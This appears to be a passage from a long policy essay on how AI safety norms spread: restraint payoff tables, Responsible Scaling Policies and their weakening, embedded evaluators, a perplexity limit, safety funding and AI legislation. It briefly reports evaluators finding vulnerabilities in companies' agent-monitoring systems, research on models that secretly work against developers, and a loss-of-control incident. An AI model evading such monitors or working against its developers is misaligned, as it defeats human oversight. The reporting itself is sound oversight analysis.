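Political scientists have studied this kind of spread most closely among governments. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, advocates try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, did this after he saw thousands of wounded soldiers left untended at the battle of Solferino in 1859, and his campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm largely because others have and they want to look respectable. In the third, internalisation, people follow the norm without thinking about it, as with women's right to vote, which hardly any government now debates.

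Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have adopted it. About 20 states, roughly a third of those that then existed, had given women the vote by 1930, and the rest followed faster. Some 60 states backed a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

This is weak evidence for a precise figure, because both norms succeeded and so cannot show how many others reached a third and stopped there. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that nobody had yet explained why tipping happens when it does. The figure is close to the 25 per cent from Centola's experiment and the 30 per cent from research on women in politics, but governments deciding whether to give up a weapon have little in common with players agreeing on a name for a face.

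They also argued that some states matter more than others, either because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them or because other governments respect them. Britain and France made land mines, so their support mattered more than that of a country that neither made nor used them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, but the ban could still achieve much of its purpose because each country that gives up mines reduces the number in the ground.

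Holdouts do more damage in AI. If a hundred countries without a frontier developer adopted strict rules, they would make up more than half of the world's states, but companies elsewhere could still build the same models unless they needed those countries' customers. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI to be in operation by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged the appeal unlikely to produce concrete rules, largely because of American opposition. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it, but their chief executives had not.

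### Why companies copy one another

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike. Governments or powerful partners may press them to adopt a practice. Organisations that are uncertain what works may copy one that seems successful. Their staff may also share a profession, with the same training and contacts, and so bring the same ideas to every employer. A practice can spread for any of these reasons even if it does not work.

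Decoupling is therefore a constant risk, especially when organisations adopt a practice to satisfy someone else. In a 1994 study of large American corporations, James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many had announced long-term incentive plans for their chief executives and then made little or no use of them, though the announcements alone had pleased shareholders. An AI company that publishes a safety policy because ministers expect one has a similar incentive to publish it and do nothing more.

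### When rivals can tip one another

Among companies, as among engineers, a cascade needs holding back to become more attractive as others hold back. Suppose six developers each choose between restraint, which means delaying a model until its safeguards are ready, and racing. The tables give one company's payoff, on an invented scale, for each combination of its own choice and a rival's. In the first, the company prefers restraint as long as the rival also restrains itself:

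| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 1 |

Racing ahead of a cautious rival wins customers, but not enough to make up for the greater danger of a disaster. If a share p of the company's rivals restrain themselves, and its payoff is the average over all of them, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so restraint is better when p exceeds a half. If two of the six developers commit to restraint, each of the others sees two of its five rivals, or 40 per cent, holding back, and races. If three commit, the share is 60 per cent and the others also choose restraint.

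The second table changes one number, the reward for racing while the rival holds back:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Racing is now worth 1 + 4p, always one more than restraint, so the sixth developer would race even if the other five were sincerely committed to restraint. What can change its choice is enforcement. If a company that races pays a penalty f whenever somebody catches it, and the chance of being caught is d, restraint becomes the better choice when

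d × f > 1.

A penalty of 4 is enough if the chance of detection is above one in four, but a penalty of 1 is never enough, no matter how good detection is.

The first table also overstates the chances of restraint if customers and investors flock to whichever company is ahead. One company that kept racing could then undermine the others' restraint. The tipping point would be all the developers instead of half, making each one critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense.

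Executives' statements cannot show which table describes their industry. In both tables, every company prefers general restraint, worth 4, to a general race, worth 1, so an executive in either industry could sincerely call for everybody to slow down. The tables differ in how companies respond when one of them does slow down. Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026 is a small test, because rivals that wanted only reassurance should become more willing to delay their own models.

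### A promise to stop, copied and weakened

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy that tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities, which it called a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if, for example, it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause training until it could.

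All three of DiMaggio and Powell's reasons helped the idea spread. The evaluators at METR, then called ARC Evals, had worked on the idea and promoted it, and a list of posts on METR's website dates their public case for such policies to a week after Anthropic's policy. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that they continued to help companies write these policies, so members of one small profession helped write several companies' rules. The British government added pressure by asking developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. And since nobody knew how to manage these risks, a rival's policy was an obvious model to copy.

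At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish such policies by the following February. Only three of them had already done so. Governments had organised the event and sought the signatures, so government pressure explains the jump from three companies with policies to 16 promising them better than a cascade that began at a tipping point of 19 per cent. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with a published policy included Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and by the end of that year 12 companies had one.

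The promise to stop became weaker over the same period:

| Date | Who | What happens if safeguards are inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It pauses training |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | It does not release a "high" risk model or further develop a "critical" one |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | It pauses, or adds further precautions |
| May 2024 | The Seoul signatories | They do not develop or deploy the model at all |
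| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It does not pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors |

Google DeepMind also wrote in a 2025 version that its use of the policy might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Such conditions are reasonable under the first payoff table, where a developer benefits from restraint only if others are restrained too. But if every developer's promise depends on the others keeping theirs, one developer that breaks its promise can free all the others from their commitments.

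Anthropic's revision mattered most because Anthropic had started the practice. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company replaced its firm promise to pause with a commitment to publish regular reports on its models' risks and its plans for reducing them. Finnemore and Sikkink's account does not predict this, because in it the advocate wins over the holdouts rather than moving towards them once they have outwardly adopted the norm.

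The policies were entering law as companies loosened them. California had passed its frontier AI law by the end of 2025 and New York was about to follow, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). California requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and obey it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but it lets them decide what the policy promises. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost the hypothetical developer $100 million, so a single fine would be at most 1 per cent of what it saved by breaking its policy. The law also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pledge about eight weeks after the law took effect, but the timing is not evidence that the law caused the change, because competition is enough to explain it.

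### How well companies keep their policies

Most outside assessments grade companies' written policies, which are easier to observe than their conduct. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues marked the twelve policies against 65 criteria and gave them scores from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best part of every policy would have scored 52 per cent, so even copying the best practices in the industry would have left it far short of meeting the criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used a wider set of measures in July 2025. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people.

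*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, came closer to measuring compliance. It compared the public conduct of 16 companies with their earlier commitments, made in 2023. The average score was just over 50 per cent. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the study relied on public information, a company that guarded its weights well but did not say so publicly would also have scored zero.

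Whether a company has followed its own safety policy can depend on how the policy is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own policy required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the policy's wording had been ambiguous. An outside body with authority to interpret the policy could have settled the dispute, but OpenAI had written the policy and was also the first to judge whether it had complied.

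California has since taken OpenAI to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, but a judgment against the company could make breaking a safety promise cost far more than a $1 million fine.

The policies have changed some of what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third-level safeguards, including tighter security and filters to keep the model from helping with weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Its policy had called for this extra work, but complying did not require the company to stop anything.

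The company has also kept the weaker promise of 2026. It published risk reports in February and August and let outsiders review parts of them. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on the danger that AI might automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version as a result. Readers cannot independently check much of that section because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, it relies substantially on evidence Anthropic has not made public, such as internal tests and a staff survey. Developers have thus taken up writing, testing and reporting in practice, but the promise to stop has spread mainly as a stated commitment.

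### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed narrowing this gap by having outside evaluators work inside each developer, companies coordinate the pace of development, and countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. This step makes sense even in a prisoner's dilemma, because evaluators who can see inside a company raise d, the chance of detecting a broken promise, and a company gives up much less by admitting them than by delaying a model.

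OpenAI's Altman pledged the same day to match the promise and said evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). At the end of the month, six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, accepted independent evaluation as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord has no legal force and does not specify how to carry out the evaluations.

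Companies were already letting METR examine their internal systems before the pledges. According to METR's list, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a study for which several developers gave METR their most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited reasoning. The companies decided which private information METR could publish.

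The Hugging Face investigation exposed the weakness of working by invitation. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood two days on its premises. This grew to six days over three visits, but they received the fuller set of records only on the last visit. Evaluators who need future invitations also have a reason to be gentle with developers, even if nobody asks them to be. The investigators stood by their findings but said that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*.

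The hardest issue in the negotiations that followed was what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

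The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder for evaluators to compare companies and pass on good practice, as members of a shared profession do.

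Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company divides evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier, which has the widest access. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is still in the first.

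OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has a team of the same size as METR's at Anthropic, so the two sets of terms are easy to compare:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
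| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of an internal risk assessor | Selected models, training data and records |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model design | Whatever it considers a security risk, a trade secret or technically infeasible to share |
| Publication | No company veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential information, whose effect Apollo can explain |

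Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. That right is a useful safeguard because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

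The other agreements are narrower or vaguer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which sounds more like consulting than oversight. METR can set its own priorities within one large training run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

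Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. An employee would learn a great deal from Slack and from talking to colleagues. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. His conclusion seems right. Evaluators now work inside both companies, so the practice has actually spread, but OpenAI adopted less of it than it promised.

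Even limited access has given outsiders information they would not otherwise have had. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found new vulnerabilities. In November, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new laws. The evaluators' capacity also limits what they find. During the Hugging Face investigation, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt said the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident.

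The terms give evaluators a right to publish but no power to stop a training run. In the equation for enforcement, they raise d, the chance of detection, and leave f, the penalty, to customers, investors, courts and the company's own staff. If an unfavorable report does a developer little harm, better detection will not deter it.

### A common limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took up Amodei's second step, coordination between companies. In a September essay quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. On 22 November he proposed that companies agree on common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist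 proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) adds that an industry standard would define the first limit and the milestones for going beyond it.

The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

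perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as a model that gives each token a probability of 1/4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum score.

A number of this kind has advantages over a promise to pause when a model is "dangerous", because a company can calculate it during training and others can check it if they have the model and the text. But comparisons between models are fair only if everyone uses the same text and accounts for differences in how models divide it into tokens. Companies are usually tempted to make their models look better on tests, but those close to the floor would have a reason to make theirs look worse.

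Perplexity could also miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Mills describes this as one of the techniques behind recent rapid gains. A model could become much better at breaking into computers this way without getting any better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki allowed for this by proposing "perplexity and other measurements", but the other measurements would have to detect such gains.

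Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He also linked it to the White House Accord, under which the companies had agreed to develop standards, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*. OpenAI later published figures on how its own models' perplexity had changed over time, which Mowshowitz considered an excellent sign. Rivals would need such figures to negotiate a limit, so publishing them goes further than an endorsement.

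Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin. Both omissions make the proposal easy to support. A limit that no company expects to reach for two years would restrain none of them until then, so Altman could endorse it without giving anything up. The proposal will not change what companies do until they accept a limit that stops one of them from training a model it already wants to build.

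## Funders and policymakers

A government can impose a limit even if companies don't agree on one, and philanthropists can pay for the research and expertise it would require. But the funders of AI safety have very little money compared with the industry, and few legislators know much about AI. If funders or legislators change the technology's direction, it will probably be because of where the funders put their money or which posts the legislators hold.

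### How a little money can steer a field

Most research money follows existing work. A university replaces a retiring chemist with another chemist, and a company pays for whatever will improve its next product. A funder with a tiny share of all science funding can therefore supply nearly all the money for a problem that everyone else neglects.

Funding training lets a foundation influence more work than it pays for. Suppose a foundation pays $100,000 for each of 200 fellowships in a new subject, or $20 million in all. If half the fellows stay in the subject, and universities and companies employ them for 30 years at $150,000 a year, their salaries total $450 million. The foundation has paid about 4 per cent of the combined total, but it decided what those 100 people learned to work on. They will also train their successors and review other people's grant applications. The plan fails if nobody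 else hires the fellows, so the foundation has to choose a subject in which others will want to hire.

The Rockefeller Foundation did something like this for molecular biology. In 1932 it put a mathematician, Warren Weaver, in charge of its natural sciences programme. He thought the tools of physics and chemistry could transform biology, and he paid for instruments, fellowships and small research teams. He named the field in a 1938 report. The historian Lily Kay estimates that the foundation spent about $25 million on the field in the United States between 1932 and 1959.

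Weaver's grants drew the chemist Linus Pauling from minerals towards proteins, and a Rockefeller fellowship brought the physicist Max Delbrück to America, where he helped found the genetics of viruses that infect bacteria. In Cambridge, the Rockefeller Foundation supported Max Perutz's research on proteins for years before Britain's Medical Research Council took over the funding. James Watson and Francis Crick were working in Perutz's unit when they discovered the structure of DNA.

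Weaver later cited a count showing that the foundation had supported 15 of the 18 scientists who won Nobel prizes for work related to molecular genetics between 1954 and 1965. But the foundation looked for promising people, and many of them might have succeeded without it. Historians disagree about how much difference the foundation made. Robert Kohler, in *Partners in Science* (1991), portrays Weaver as an active manager who shaped research by working closely with scientists. Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), goes further and argues that the foundation and a few elite universities taught biologists to look for the explanation of life in molecules. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation deserved much less credit, because it mostly moved physicists' instruments into biology and passed over more original ideas, such as the institute that Joseph Needham and his colleagues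 wanted to set up in Cambridge.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as steering. Weaver had a clearer influence on which instruments biologists had by 1950, and on how many physicists and chemists had joined them, than on the discovery of DNA's structure. He did not plan that discovery, and several other funders contributed to it.

### What safety funders spend

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main philanthropic funders of AI safety as of 1 November:

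| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
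| Together | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money is counted twice because the funders also give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but had not published a list of them by November. Even so, funding is growing. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives narrower figures for technical safety, security and training, with $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026.

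Public money is harder to add up. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. It also runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, to which philanthropists, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have contributed. In the United States, Manifund lists a government programme that offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on problems such as controlling AI.

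Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is roughly $390 for every philanthropic dollar in the table, so philanthropists cannot slow AI down by outspending these companies.

The 390-to-1 ratio is a poor measure of how underfunded safety research is, because the companies spend mainly on data centres and chips, many of which serve ordinary cloud customers, while safety funders mostly pay for people. The table also leaves out the companies' own spending on safety. At $300,000 per researcher, $1.85 billion would employ about 6,000 people for a year, 16 times as many as Glass.ai found doing safety-related work at four frontier developers, so the field may run short of suitable people before it runs short of money.

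Funders are spending heavily on recruitment. Kairos, which supports university groups on AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. By November, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity and to new projects. Funders also support work that no company has a reason to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose original backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival developers.

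Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the field's expected funding in 2026, so a misjudgement on its part could affect the whole field. It also funds BlueDot, which has taken over Coefficient Giving's programme for career changers, so applicants to either organisation depend partly on the same donors. Funders can also influence what their grantees say. In October, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it found some of the recipient's public statements objectionable.

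Much of the future funding may come from the AI industry. The technology site TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion, 20 times the total in the table, although most of it could go to causes other than AI safety. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of the companies would then depend on their share prices. A strict law that lowered those prices would also shrink its supporters' budgets. Some funders are trying to avoid this dependence. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient Giving says that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to a malaria charity.

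### Money with a seat on the board

A grant or investment can buy formal power if it comes with a board seat. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, the funder's co-founder, joined OpenAI's board. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, became a director that year. In 2023 Toner was one of the four directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, so a modest grant had helped put safety-minded people in a position to remove him.

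OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had committed some $13 billion to OpenAI and could offer jobs to OpenAI's entire staff. An investor's conditions, like an employee's threat to resign, matter only if the company would lose more by refusing than by agreeing. If other investors are eager to supply the same money, the company will probably choose them over one who insists on slower releases. Anthropic tried to protect its board from investor pressure by letting a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, choose a majority of the directors. This could keep safety-minded directors in office, but they would still have to raise money to develop the next model.

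### When experts take office

The political scientist Peter Haas explained in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) how experts can change government policy. The members of an epistemic community share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for testing those beliefs and a policy they want adopted.

Experts gain influence when a government cannot predict the consequences of a problem and so does not know which policy would serve its own interests. The government asks experts for advice, and some of them take posts in ministries, agencies and international bodies, where they write proposals and brief negotiators. The government may then adopt a policy it would not otherwise have chosen, and keep it after the initial alarm has faded because the experts are still in their posts. Very few experts can be enough, since only a handful of officials draft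 any one treaty. But they need to agree, because a minister who hears conflicting advice can follow whichever suits him.

Haas's main example was the effort to protect the ozone layer. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody knew how much ozone would be lost, and the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss from 16.5 per cent in 1979 to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

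Governments and international agencies asked for a joint assessment, which about 150 scientists completed by 1986. Officials who shared the scientists' concern already worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme. The chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, pressed for eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Haas argued that the experts had persuaded both the US government and DuPont, the largest producer, and that other governments and companies then had to respond.

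James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe gave more weight to profit in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. It was also better placed than most competitors to develop substitutes, which would cost more and sell only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol.

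The timing fits poorly with the simplest version of this explanation, because substitutes for many uses were neither cheap nor ready when DuPont changed its position. The company had suspended most of its research on them around 1980 and expected to need about five more years. The prospect of regulation made the research worthwhile, and the scientists and officials did much to create that prospect.

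But Europe's behaviour fits the commercial explanation well. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, yet the British government resisted deep cuts in CFCs, which the country's largest chemical company made. Haas could answer that fewer of the concerned experts held office there. Probably the experts put strict CFC limits on the agenda, and the low cost to industry allowed governments to agree to them.

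Experts on AI lack both of the advantages that experts on CFCs had. In the AI Impacts survey, as many researchers wanted faster development as wanted slower development, so a minister can find a qualified adviser who holds either view. Frontier models are also nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, whereas CFCs were a fiftieth of DuPont's.

### Who pays the advisers

Safety-minded researchers have taken government posts, including Geoffrey Irving at Britain's AI safety institute and Paul Christiano at the American one. Those posts depend on political leaders. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave it a mission closer to industry's.

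Philanthropists also pay for advisers directly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit with funding from Open Philanthropy, trains specialists in technology and pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that its fellows were working for senators central to AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the network drew attention from present harms to distant catastrophes, and that it favoured licences that would protect the leading companies. Moskovitz had invested in one of them, Anthropic, and Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

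Supporters can reply that Congress needs the help. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and cannot match what AI companies pay. Without outside fellows, offices would lean more on lobbyists. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Each office also chooses its fellow, and the elected member still decides how to vote.

An adviser can influence legislation without voting on it, because the person who summarises a bill for a busy senator affects which objections she hears. If the same donor trains the adviser, funds the think tank he consults and supports the campaigners who visit the office, three apparently independent opinions may have one source. Haas's theory describes the same process more favourably. Experts who agree with one another take posts and use them to promote a policy, which can be seen as expertise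 or as capture.

An adviser's influence can outlast the policy they helped to draft. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at the think tank RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order made companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in a law that year. Two members of Congress also used it in a 2026 bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). However, the threshold only determines which developers a law covers, not what they must do.

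Disclosing who pays each adviser and having more funders with different views would help outsiders judge this influence. They would learn more by comparing how offices with and without fellows amended the same bills, although offices that ask for a fellow may already care about the subject.

### One governor and 120 legislators

A bill becomes law only if it gets past everyone who can stop it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are its chances at each stage, given that it survived the earlier ones, then

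chance of passing = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

A bill that must pass five stages, with an 80 per cent chance at each, becomes law only about a third of the time. A committee chair can reduce that chance to almost nothing by refusing the bill a hearing. An official who drafts the definitions can make the law much weaker without changing its chance of passing.

California has 40 state senators and 80 assembly members. A bill normally needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, for a total of 62. If the governor vetoes it, supporters need two-thirds of each house, or 27 and 54 votes, for a total of 81. The governor's consent is therefore worth 19 legislators' votes. In practice it is worth more, because the legislature has not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

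In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering how people used them. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended more transparency. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. Anthropic had already endorsed SB 53, and The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* describes the bill's main requirements at the time of the endorsement.

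| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must take reasonable care to prevent severe harm | Developers publish their own plan and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, more for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

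Newsom was governor and Wiener sponsored the bill in both years, and the legislature had changed little, so a growing share of safety-minded lawmakers cannot explain why the first bill failed and the second became law. Wiener wrote a second bill that Newsom was willing to sign. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, later wrote that safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws because little else had seemed possible.

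Other governors have used the same power in different ways. New York's Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Connecticut's Ned Lamont, who had threatened to veto earlier AI bills, signed a broad one in 2026 despite a technology trade group's request that he veto it. In May 2026, Colorado's Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law that removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

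### Elections, money and Congress

Numbers matter more when many people hold the same position. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Few of the 99 were safety-minded in the sense used here, since many cared more about children, artists or their states' independence. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also had unusual influence. She had negotiated a compromise to keep a weaker ban, and support for it collapsed when she withdrew.

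The industry has spent heavily to elect sympathetic lawmakers, partly through Leading the Future, the super PAC to which Greg Brockman cancelled his second donation. Meta also put $65 million into the midterm elections and then took back $25 million, according to a report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The money may still have helped particular candidates even as the public turned against the industry.

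The election changed who could write the FRONTIER Act, which began as a joint bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced in July, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. After the election, Trahan published an outline that would allow stricter state laws, and Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without Obernolte.

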